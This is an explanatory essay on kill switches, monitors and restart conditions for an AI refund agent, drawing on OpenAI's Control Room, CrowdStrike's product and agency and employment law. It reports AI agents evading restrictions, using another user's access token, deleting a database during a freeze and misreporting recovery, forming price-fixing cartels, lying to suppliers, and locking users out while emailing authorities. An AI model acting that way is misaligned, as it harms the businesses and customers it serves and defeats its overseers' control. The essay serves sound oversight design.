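A retailer can't rely on an instruction telling the agent to stop after refunding £15,000 in an hour, though this would be the simplest breaker. The agent might obey, but the retailer needs a breaker for when it can't trust the agent's judgement. The agent could also forget the instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

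Safety researchers call an agent interruptible if people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the controls. The stop must therefore work without the agent's cooperation. In guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure that the agent can't alter. For the refund agent, the kill switch could be a small program between the agent and the payment system, with its own login and its own running total.

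The extra check need not slow the agent down. *Five-Plane* reports a trial implementation of its decision software in which each decision took less than ten millionths of a second. The trial did not test the complete design on a live agent, so the result is evidence only that the check itself is fast.

### What to cut

The breaker can cut the agent's access to its AI model, credentials (logins and keys), tools or network connection. What keeps running depends on which of these it cuts.

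| Cut | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | New decisions by the agent | Ordinary software that is finishing work the agent gave it |
| Credentials | Every action that needs the cancelled login | Planning, and actions under other logins |
| Tools | The chosen function, such as refunds | Other functions, such as stock orders |
| Network | Contact with other systems | Programs on the agent's own computer |

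The retailer's best first step is to revoke the refund agent's credentials for the payment system, because no refund can go out without them. If the retailer cut off only the model, refunds already in a queue could still go out. It can cut off the model a moment later to stop the agent from making more plans. If the agent has passed work to other agents, the retailer must cut them off too.

Credentials that expire quickly provide a backup if an order to cancel them never arrives. The *Five-Plane* design gives every permission an expiry time, which an agent can't extend when it passes the permission to another agent. If the refund agent's login lasted five minutes, refusing to renew it would end the refunds within that time, even without a cancellation order. Refunds made in those five minutes could still cost the retailer £36,000, so it needs the cancellation order as well.

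### OpenAI's Control Room and CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room in November 2026 to stop AI models in its own research infrastructure, where it trains and tests them. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. A job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the job is safe to run. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job's number still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the software refuses the request. The rest of the job may keep running, but without further output from the model.

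According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes a more exact definition, in which 35 seconds is the maximum time between Control Room receiving the instruction and the job being unable to make further progress. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid checking each of a huge number of requests afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. As CIOL points out, OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of false alarms. The 35-second figure is therefore still the company's own claim.

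If Control Room breaks down, model output stops. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. The retailer should copy this, although every breaker failure would then cause a false trip. An hour without the refund agent costs about £830, and the faulty agent would pay out that much in seven seconds. A hospital might instead keep a system running when its breaker fails, if patients depend on that system.

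Being able to stop a system quickly helps only if a person or another system orders the stop. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system detected that a model had reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Knight Capital had the same problem in 2012. OpenAI now uses a second model to monitor the training of its most advanced models, which can order Control Room to stop a job without waiting for a person.

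The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, a product it sells to businesses for finding and monitoring their AI agents. When an administrator triggers the switch, the agent loses its connection through a gateway, the software that passes its requests to AI models. The product logs the action. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as a quick way to control access to AI models and as a foundation for wider containment.

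CrowdStrike also advertises the ability to block an agent from restarting and remove its access to the company network, and says it will "soon" be able to stop an agent on the computer where it runs. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports a narrower launch, in which the gateway can block access to models but controls for individual computers, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers are still in development. Because the press release mixes present and future functions, buyers should ask which ones work today.

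| | OpenAI's Control Room | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Users | OpenAI's own researchers | Businesses that buy Falcon Guardian |
| What it stops | A model's output to a particular job | An agent's access to AI models |
| Who orders the stop | A person or a monitoring system | An authorised administrator |
| Stopping time | At most 35 seconds after the instruction, according to OpenAI | No figure in the launch press release |

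In *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, Subin (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's chief business officer compared the product to a circuit breaker. The product is closer to a manual kill switch with a reset, because a person must decide both to cut the agent off and to restore its access. Subin also reports the objection that an emergency stop is too complicated to build across many systems, data centres and models. That is a serious problem for a company with thousands of agents, but the retailer's task is much easier because it has one agent and one payment system.

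Several other companies sell similar controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or remove its access to particular tools and data. Another, from Trust3 AI, can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. But a security score may be a poor guide to whether an agent is losing the retailer money, since an agent can misread the refund policy without having been hacked.

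### What a delay costs

Suppose the faulty refund agent pays out £120 a second, and an employee notices after ten minutes and orders a stop that takes 35 seconds. The agent runs for 635 seconds and pays out £76,200. An automatic breaker with a limit of £15,000 an hour trips after 125 seconds, with the hour's total starting at zero. With the same 35-second stop, the agent runs for 160 seconds and pays out £19,200.

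| What happens | Time until the refunds stop | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system refuses refunds above £15,000 | 125 seconds | £15,000 |
| The breaker trips at £15,000 and takes 35 seconds | 160 seconds | £19,200 |
| A person orders the stop after 10 minutes | 635 seconds | £76,200 |
| A person orders the stop after 30 minutes | 1,835 seconds | £220,200 |
| A person orders the stop after two and a half hours | 9,035 seconds | £1,084,200 |

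An instant stop would save a worthwhile £4,200 in each of the last four cases, but the ten minutes the employee takes to decide cost £72,000. The retailer should therefore automate the decision before it spends money on a faster switch. Putting the limit in the payment system itself is cheapest, because the system then blocks any refund over the limit.

The automatic breaker would usually trip slightly sooner than the table suggests, because it also counts ordinary refunds. If the agent had already paid about £3,300 of these in the past hour, the breaker would trip after 97 seconds and the faulty refunds would total about £15,900. The breaker would not trip on a slow fault. An agent that pays one undeserved £40 refund a minute loses £57,600 a day but never comes near £15,000 in an hour, so the retailer would still depend on somebody noticing or on another trigger.

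People also need a rule for alerts that they can't immediately explain. In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule that teams should pause an activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. For the refund agent, however, pausing first and investigating afterwards would be better. Half an hour of unnecessary suspension costs the retailer about £420, while half an hour of the fault costs £216,000, so pausing first is cheaper as long as at least about one alert in 500 is real. The balance may be different for OpenAI, because interrupting its training runs is expensive.

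OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. The retailer's basic breaker should cost far less to run, because adding up refunds doesn't require an AI model.

### From slowing down to shutting down

*AGENTSAFE* describes responses ranging from slowing an agent to an irreversible kill switch, so the retailer can act on weak evidence without losing the whole day's work.

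Slowing the agent is the mildest response. A limit of one refund every ten seconds is more than four times the agent's average rate, so on most days shoppers would hardly notice it. In the ten minutes before the employee sees the fault, the agent would refund at most £2,400 instead of £72,000. The retailer could keep such a limit permanently and raise it for the days after Christmas.

Pausing is a stronger response. The *Five-Plane* paper defines a pause with three inputs: the agent's current state σ, a condition φ for resuming and an optional time limit τ. The control software saves the state and creates a token that lets the agent continue from that state. The agent resumes when φ becomes true or τ runs out.

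The time limit suits a brief check, such as waiting for another system to confirm an address, but like the software breaker's timer, it does not suit faults that need repair. A breaker for the refund agent should have no τ, and φ should be the restart condition in the contract. If the agent was suspended halfway through a bad plan to refund 9,000 people, it will continue that plan when it resumes from σ. Even a good plan can go out of date overnight if a clerk refunds some of the shoppers by hand. After a real fault, the retailer should keep σ as evidence and start the agent afresh.

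A pause also needs a rule for unfinished work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel*, part of a tool for running tests on AI models, distinguishes "drain" from "pause". Both stop new work, but drain lets current work finish, while pause has an option to hold it where it is. Draining suits the refund agent when it is only too busy, since each refund will end with a proper record. If the refunds themselves are wrong, the retailer should stop new refunds and hold those in progress.

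Isolation separates the agent from the payment system, customer records and other agents, but leaves its memory intact for engineers to examine. It is the right response if somebody may have manipulated the agent through fake complaints. Shutting the agent down ends its programs, cancels its logins and stops any tasks it left running in the background. This can also destroy its working memory, so engineers should save a copy first if that won't delay the shutdown.

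The breaker can move to a stronger response automatically, for instance by pausing the agent if slowing it has not brought refunds back to normal within five minutes. A person should have to approve any move to a milder response, since a return to normal may only mean that the restriction is working.

### Payments already sent

Suspending an agent does not reverse the payments it has already sent. To reverse them, the retailer needs a complete list of the agent's actions, a way to undo each one and, often, the cooperation of someone outside the company.

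The *Five-Plane* paper borrows the saga pattern, which divides a long task into steps and pairs each with an action that undoes it. If the agent has ordered 50 lamps and reserved a delivery van, the software cancels the van and then the lamps. The paper also requires the business to classify actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and to explicitly permit the irreversible ones.

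The refund agent takes all three kinds of action. The retailer can usually cancel a stock order until the wholesaler ships it. A refund is partly reversible. Some payment companies let a retailer cancel a refund they have not yet processed, but after that the retailer must ask the shopper to return the money. The retailer cannot unsend an e-mail telling a shopper that a refund is on its way, and the shopper may reasonably insist that the retailer pay the refund.

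Delay adds to this work. In the example, 480 refunds go out with the automatic breaker, and 1,905 go out with the employee who notices after ten minutes. If a clerk needed ten minutes to recover each one, the work would take 80 hours in the first case and more than 317 in the second. Some shoppers will have spent the money or will ignore the letters. The clerk must also leave alone the few correct refunds in each batch.

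A stop can also interrupt a refund after the agent has sent the request but before the reply arrives, so the retailer doesn't know whether the payment went through. The usual protection is an idempotency token, a unique code attached to each request. If the agent resends the request with the same code after the restart, the payment system matches it to the original and doesn't pay twice. Without the token, the retailer has to check every unanswered request by hand.

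It's easier to delay payments than to recover them. If the retailer held every approved refund for 15 minutes, the employee who noticed after ten minutes could stop the whole £76,200. Shoppers already wait days for many refunds, so the delay would barely affect them. The breaker would have to freeze the holding queue as well as the agent, and the retailer would still need the automatic limit for nights when nobody is watching.

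### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes two duties to enable or carry out a stop, but both apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A safe state matters when a system controls machinery, because cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause an accident.

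Article 26 requires the deployer, the business that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

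These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

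Issuing refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the retailer probably has no duty to stop the system under either article. It would have one if it used an AI system to decide which individual shoppers could buy on credit. Even then, Article 26 would not require it to suspend a system that was only losing the retailer's money, because the duty protects people's health, safety and rights. A business that wants to protect its own interests has to do so in the contract.

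China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. The United States had no federal equivalent in early November 2026. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported in August that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. According to Subin, members of both parties introduced legislation over the summer that would require AI companies to build shutdown capabilities into their models, but it was still only a proposal when she wrote in November. The duty she describes would fall on the companies that make the models, so the retailer would still have to arrange its own way to stop refunds.

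### How OpenAI restored a suspended model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended and partly restored a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had used the model internally for open-ended work, including mathematics that the company says led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the persistence that made the model useful also gave it more chances to do things its users had not authorised. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way to continue, while earlier models tended to stop.

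OpenAI noticed this during a limited internal trial and halted access. It studied the incidents and turned them into new tests. It then retrained the model, rebuilt parts of its monitoring system and restored access with restrictions.

OpenAI found that its models were forgetting instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them, and the model then followed its instructions for longer. Restarting the old version with closer monitoring would not have stopped the forgetting, and the monitor would have had to catch every lapse.

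The new monitor reviews the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, because steps that each look harmless can add up to a forbidden action. It can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI lets the user continue if the alarm is false, and it has made the model's actions and the monitor's interventions easier to inspect.

Letting the user decide whether to restart the system is quick and limits the disruption from false trips, but it leaves the decision with somebody who wants the task finished. At the retailer, a customer-service manager with 2,000 waiting shoppers would also be under pressure to restart it. A finance manager would be a better choice, since losses from a wrong restart come out of the finance department's budget.

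OpenAI also restarted with restrictions after the incident in September. It resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. The retailer could also restart its agent with restrictions, letting it order stock while clerks handle refunds.

### Restarting the refund agent

The refund agent can restart in a supervised trial, like the software breaker's half-open state, but it should first pass tests that use no real money. Suppose the agent misread a new line in the refund policy and began paying £40 to everyone who complained. The supplier corrects the instructions and runs the agent on the complaints from the day of the fault, with the payment system disconnected. The supplier should also test it on a week of ordinary complaints, because an agent that has become too strict would pass the first test by refusing every refund.

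The next step is limited operation with real money. The retailer might allow 100 refunds on the first day and have a clerk check each one, which would take less than two hours at a minute each. A day without mistakes would be encouraging but weak evidence. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* cases goes wrong, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. For 100 refunds that is 3 per cent, which at full volume could still mean 60 wrong refunds a day, worth £2,400.

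Showing that the agent's mistake rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 refunds without a mistake. At 100 a day this would take a month, during which the retailer would lose most of the agent's value. Raising the daily limit from 100 to 400, then 1,000, then 2,000 would produce 3,500 refunds in four days, and checking them would take a clerk about 58 hours. The calculation assumes that future complaints resemble those in the trial, so the retailer should not rely on a trial from a quiet week at Christmas.

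The backlog can trip the breaker again. After a day's suspension, 2,000 refunds worth £80,000 may be waiting. If the repaired agent processes them as fast as it can, it will reach the £15,000 limit after 375 refunds and stop, even though every refund is correct. Even at full operation, the agent would need about seven hours to clear the backlog within the limit while also handling new complaints. During limited operation, clerks will have to handle most of the backlog.

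The contract should not require all this after a false trip. If the retailer quickly finds that a product recall caused the refunds, four more days of restrictions could needlessly cost it tens of thousands of pounds. The schedule below completes the restart paragraph of the illustrative clause and sets out a shorter restart process for false trips.

**Schedule 3: Conditions for restarting the Agent**

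1. **False trip.** If the Customer's [finance manager] confirms in writing that the Agent was working properly, the Supplier shall restart the Agent within [30] minutes. Paragraphs 2 to 6 do not then apply. This paragraph does not apply while the law forbids the Supplier to run the Agent.
2. **Cause.** The Supplier shall give the Customer a written explanation of the fault and the repair. If the Supplier cannot find the cause, it shall say so, and the Agent may restart only under extra limits that the Customer approves.
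3. **Unfinished actions.** The Supplier shall list every refund and order that the Agent sent without receiving a reply. The parties shall establish what happened to each one before the Agent restarts.
4. **Testing.** The Supplier shall run the repaired Agent on the requests from the day of the fault and from [seven] ordinary days, without making payments. It shall also trip the breaker and show that refunds and orders stop within [35] seconds.
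5. **Limited operation.** The Agent may issue up to [100] refunds on the first day, [400] on the second, [1,000] on the third and [2,000] on the fourth. The Customer shall check each refund. If it finds a serious error, it shall suspend the Agent again.
6. **Full operation.** The Agent may return to full operation when the Customer's [finance manager] approves this in writing.

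## What it means to act against a business's interests

Schedule 1 of the refund agent's contract, which is meant to list the conditions that trip the breaker, is still blank. To fill it in, the retailer and the supplier must agree which acts count as acting against the retailer's interests. They could choose acts that exceed the agent's authority, lose the retailer money, expose the retailer to legal or reputational harm, or defeat the purpose the retailer uses the agent for. A lawyer could defend any of these definitions, but each one on its own would let the agent keep running despite some serious faults.

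*Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists harms that AI agents can cause. Some affect outsiders before they affect the business: wrong orders sent to suppliers, biased rejections of job applicants, misleading information given to consumers, and illegal use of personal data. Others affect the business directly, such as lost profit on a mispriced product, fines, disruption, customers who leave after a public mistake, and deleted data. Bristows, another law firm, adds stolen data and security breaches.

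Clifford Chance compiled its list to show which losses standard technology contracts leave with the customer. The retailer probably can't recover these losses, so a breaker most needs to prevent them. The list also shows that the definition must cover patterns of behaviour as well as single acts. Deleting a database is a single act, but nobody can tell from one rejected claim whether the refund agent treats shoppers with foreign names worse than others.

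### Acts outside the agent's authority

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was using the agent to build an app. He had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

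The agent had access to the database but no authority to delete it. Businesses give access through logins and authority through instructions, and here the agent's access was much wider than its authority. A breaker based on authority could have tripped on the first forbidden change, before anyone knew how bad the damage was. The damage was hard to judge. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent had told him that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a roll-back that covered databases, and Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. A definition that required a lasting loss might not have covered the deletion.

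Agency law has long dealt with people who exceed their instructions. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do, plus whatever is reasonably necessary to do it, which is called implied authority. Software isn't a legal person, so the refund agent is not an agent in this sense, but the idea of implied authority is still useful for judging what it may do. A retailer that tells its AI agent to order lamps has also allowed it to e-mail the wholesaler about delivery dates. A breaker that tripped on every act missing from a written list would constantly suspend the agent for acts the business had implicitly allowed.

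Unauthorised acts also need to be stopped urgently because agency law can bind a business to them. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director had run a property company as if he were its managing director, although the board had never appointed him. The Court of Appeal held the company to a contract he had made with architects, because the board had let him act in that role. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, lists AI agents' ability to make contracts for a business among the main liability issues. If the retailer's website invites shoppers to settle their claims with the refund agent, a court might hold the retailer to a £900 settlement even though the retailer had privately limited the agent to £100.

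Authority is still not enough as a definition, because an agent can do great damage with permission. The fault that pays out £120 a second does so entirely in £40 refunds, the kind the retailer wants the agent to make. The definition also counts some harmless acts as being against the retailer's interests. If the agent refunds £101 against a £100 limit because the shopper paid for postage, the retailer may be glad. A principal can approve such an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but by then the breaker has already stopped the agent.

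A test of the model Claude Opus 4.6 falls between these extremes. Researchers asked the model to submit a code change without giving it the login it needed. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it found another user's access token and used it without permission. The model was trying to do what the researchers had asked, so the act arguably served their purpose. The retailer should still want the breaker to trip, since an agent that uses someone else's login to finish a task could get round a refund limit in the same way.

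### Acts that lose money

Losing money is not enough to show that an agent has acted against a business's interests, even though most businesses use agents to make or save money. Ordinary business involves losses, and the refund agent's job is to pay money out. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, has a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench* in which agents create real businesses and try to make a profit. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had lost $503 after two sales, and another had lost $95 without selling anything. Those losses alone are not evidence that the agents did anything wrong, since new businesses often lose money at first.

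The retailer therefore has to compare the agent with a competent alternative. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 1 per cent of its refunds, losing £800 a day, and the clerks it replaced wrongly paid 2 per cent. The agent still does better than the clerks, and suspending it to prevent those errors would cost £20,000 a day.

A clearer case came in 2025, when Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The instructions told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to generate profits, but the shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts how Claudius priced metal cubes below cost, handed out discount codes when staff pressed it for them, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since nearly all the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and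 announced a plan to end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

A financial definition covers the sales below cost, but it is less clear whether it covers missed profit. When offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop gave up about $85 of profit but lost nothing it already had. If missed opportunities count, the breaker could trip on any decision that a better trader would have made differently. The experiment probably exaggerates the losses a normal office shop would suffer, because Anthropic's staff were trying to make the agent misbehave. That pressure is more realistic for a refund agent, which will attract fraudsters.

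Harmful acts can also make money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In an "arena" version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the arena. Its successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. When each ran a machine alone, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. A breaker tied to the bank balance would not have stopped Opus 5.

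Honesty does not necessarily reduce earnings. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, $15,515, and Andon Labs says that it never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that an earlier Claude model behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. These are averages over a handful of simulated runs, so the exact gaps matter little, but they are good evidence that a healthy balance is almost no indication of how the agent earned it.

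### Legal and reputational harm

If a regulator discovers a cartel, the fine can outweigh the profits. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for fixing prices. If the retailer's sales were £500 million a year, the fine could reach £50 million. At £20,000 a day, the refund agent would take almost seven years to produce that much value.

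Refunds carry a similar risk. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. A refund agent that behaved like this could save the retailer almost £80,000 a day and would make the monthly accounts look excellent, but it would also be denying many of the shoppers refunds they were legally entitled to.

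Sometimes nobody involved recognises the legal problem. In a second phase of the shop experiment, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Plenty of human managers would have made the same mistake. A definition based on legality covers the onion contract, but the breaker can trip only if somebody has thought to check for that kind of contract.

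The words "exposes the business to harm" are also too broad. If one refund in a thousand leads to an angry online review, the agent exposes the retailer to reputational harm twice a day. The definition should require that the risk be serious, judged by how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Even then, the definition would not cover Claudius giving away a tungsten cube, which broke no law and presumably didn't hurt the shop's reputation with the person who received it.

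### Acts that defeat the purpose

Giving away the tungsten cube did conflict with the purpose Anthropic had set, which was to generate profits. This definition works well for an agent that does its job badly without doing anything forbidden. It also covers the Replit agent's deletion of the database, since Lemkin was using the agent to build an app that depended on that database.

The closest idea in agency law is the duty of loyalty, which requires a legal agent to act in the principal's interests, avoid conflicts of interest and take no secret profit. Incompetence alone does not breach this duty. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a solicitor had carelessly given a lender wrong information about a house purchase. The Court of Appeal held that he had been negligent but not disloyal, because an agent who does his best for the principal is loyal even if he is incompetent.

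Claudius is difficult to classify on this test. A human manager who gave friends the shop's stock would be disloyal, and Claudius did much the same for anyone who asked, but it had nothing to gain. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and later compared the agents' outlook to that of a friend who wants to be nice. The duty's standard, which measures each act against the principal's interests, is useful for software, but software cannot owe the duty or pay damages for breaking it. The supplier has to accept that responsibility in the contract.

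Whether an agent has acted against the business's interests then depends on how the business writes down the agent's purpose. The vending simulation asks models to make as much money as they can, and a successful cartel serves that purpose. Anthropic added Seymour Cash partly to curb Claudius's indiscriminate discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the item's whole price rather than part of it. An agent whose purpose was to "reduce discounts" would have met it despite the extra refunds and credits.

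The refund agent would best achieve "reduce the cost of refunds" by refusing everyone, and "keep shoppers happy" by paying everyone. A better purpose is to pay shoppers what the law and the retailer's policy require, and nobody else. The purpose should also require lawful and honest means, which would rule out joining a cartel.

### Suspension without proof of intent

Many employment contracts let the employer suspend an employee, usually on full pay, while it investigates suspected misconduct. Some also list conduct prejudicial to the employer's interests as a ground for suspension or dismissal. In *London Borough of Lambeth v Agoreyo* (2019), a school had suspended a teacher after allegations that she had used unreasonable force on two young children. The employer did not have to prove the allegations before suspending her, but it needed reasonable and proper cause, and the Court of Appeal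 upheld the trial judge's finding that it had this.

The retailer can suspend its refund agent on weaker evidence than a school should need to suspend a teacher. Suspension may damage a teacher's career even if the investigation clears her, so employers should not suspend people automatically. Suspending the refund agent by mistake only costs money and makes shoppers wait.

An employer would normally also ask the employee for an explanation. AI agents produce explanations too, but the Replit incident is a good reason to distrust them. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", according to SFist, and apologised for a "catastrophic failure", according to Nolan (2025) in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. It had also wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible, and its account of its own reasons deserves no more trust than that claim. Engineers should still keep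 the explanation with the other logs.

An agent can also harm a business without anything like intent. In *Vending-Bench*, an earlier version of the simulation, Petersson (2025) found that every model had some failed runs, with causes such as misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders. When a vending machine is empty, its owner loses the same sales whether the agent forgot to place an order or decided not to.

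TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. That looks like knowledge of wrongdoing, but the evidence is less clear for other models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 internal simulations, and its subtitle describes the model as misbehaving "with Plausible Deniability". If the contract allowed suspension only for intentional misconduct, the supplier could contest a suspension by offering an innocent reading of the model's reasoning.

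Andon Labs uses a strict test for lying. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 lied by this test when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. The strict test makes sense for comparing the honesty of models, since they often misremember prices. The retailer needs to know only that the statement was false, because under English law a wholesaler may be able to cancel a contract that a false statement led it to sign, even if the mistake was innocent. A breaker can check each price the agent quotes against the invoices without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

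The cause matters again after the suspension, when the supplier has to repair the agent. A price list can fix an agent that forgets prices, but not one that already has the list and invents lower figures.

### Whose interests count

The people who instruct the retailer's agent have interests of their own, which can conflict with the company's. Suppose a customer-service manager earns a bonus for keeping refund costs down and tells the agent to reject valid claims until the new year. If the agent obeys, it acts against the company's interests, because the manager gains while the company faces complaints and lawsuits in January.

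Company law gives a reasonable standard for such conflicts. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, and in doing so must consider matters such as long-term consequences, employees, and relations with suppliers and customers. By that standard, shoppers' wishes alone do not decide whether an act is against the business's interests. Claudius's discounts could be against them even though customers no doubt enjoyed the lower prices. Ignoring shoppers' legal rights is different because it also harms the company.

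The contract also has to name the people whose instructions count. In the second phase of Project Vend, a staff member convinced Claudius without evidence that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The experiment's overseers had to retake control. Anyone who persuades the agent that they are in charge can widen its authority, and a trigger that detects when the agent exceeds its authority will not stop them.

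The supplier may have its own reasons to influence how the system runs, as well as to stop it. It might take a commission from one wholesaler and build the refund agent to favour that wholesaler at prices 3 per cent above the market. Each order would be within the agent's authority and the shelves would stay full. A human agent who took a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty, so the retailer should make the supplier disclose any such arrangement. Clifford Chance adds that the supplier largely controls whether an agent behaves properly, while the customer bears the consequences if the agent breaks the law. That is a good reason not to let the supplier alone decide which acts are prejudicial.

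An agent may also refuse an order. Employment law protects some refusals. In *Morrish v Henlys (Folkestone)* (1973), a garage dismissed an employee who would not go along with his manager's false records of the diesel he had drawn, and the National Industrial Relations Court held the dismissal unfair. On the same principle, the refund agent does not act against the business's interests when it refuses to reject valid claims, even if the refusal costs the manager a bonus.

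However, the agent might be wrong about the law. It could refuse to order kitchen knives because it mistakenly believes that shops may not sell them. A person should check a single refusal like this, and the agent can carry on with its other work. If it refuses hundreds of lawful orders, it is defeating its purpose and the retailer should suspend it, however good its reasons sound.

Reporting the manager to outsiders is a more drastic step. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the two models, describes scenarios in which users were committing serious wrongdoing. When testers let Opus 4 run commands on a computer and gave it an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently took bold action, including locking users out of systems and sending mass e-mails to journalists and law-enforcement officials. In one example, the model e-mailed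 the authorities about apparent plans to falsify the results of a drug trial.

These tests invited bold behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would do the same. The system card warned that such reports could be mistaken if the model had incomplete or misleading information. In its account of Project Vend, Anthropic described similar findings as models being "too righteous and over-eager" in ways that could endanger legitimate businesses. The refund agent sees only part of the retailer's records, so it may be unable to tell whether repeated refunds to one address are fraud by a manager or a hotel returning faulty lamps.

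If the fraud is real, a report hurts the manager and may save the company from a larger scandal. If it is not, the company suffers a leak and an unnecessary investigation. UK law protects workers who report wrongdoing, in some circumstances to outsiders, but an AI agent is not a worker, so the retailer has to make its own rule. It could allow the agent to report suspicions to the chair of its audit committee and treat unauthorised messages to anyone outside the company as prejudicial.

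Schedule 3 lets the finance manager approve a restart, so a dishonest one could use the suspension to roll the agent back and delete its suspicions. If the agent has reported a manager, someone other than that manager should control both the restart and the logs.

### A definition for the refund agent

| Case | Outside authority? | Loses money? | Serious legal or reputational harm? | Defeats the purpose? |
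|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deletion of the database | Yes | Little, since Replit recovered the data | Possibly | Yes |
| Claudius's discounts and gifts | Mostly not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 5's cartels | Only if its instructions forbid them | Not until a fine | Yes | Not if the purpose is only profit |
| Reports of fraud to outsiders | Yes, unless its instructions invite them | Probably | Yes | Depends on the stated purpose |

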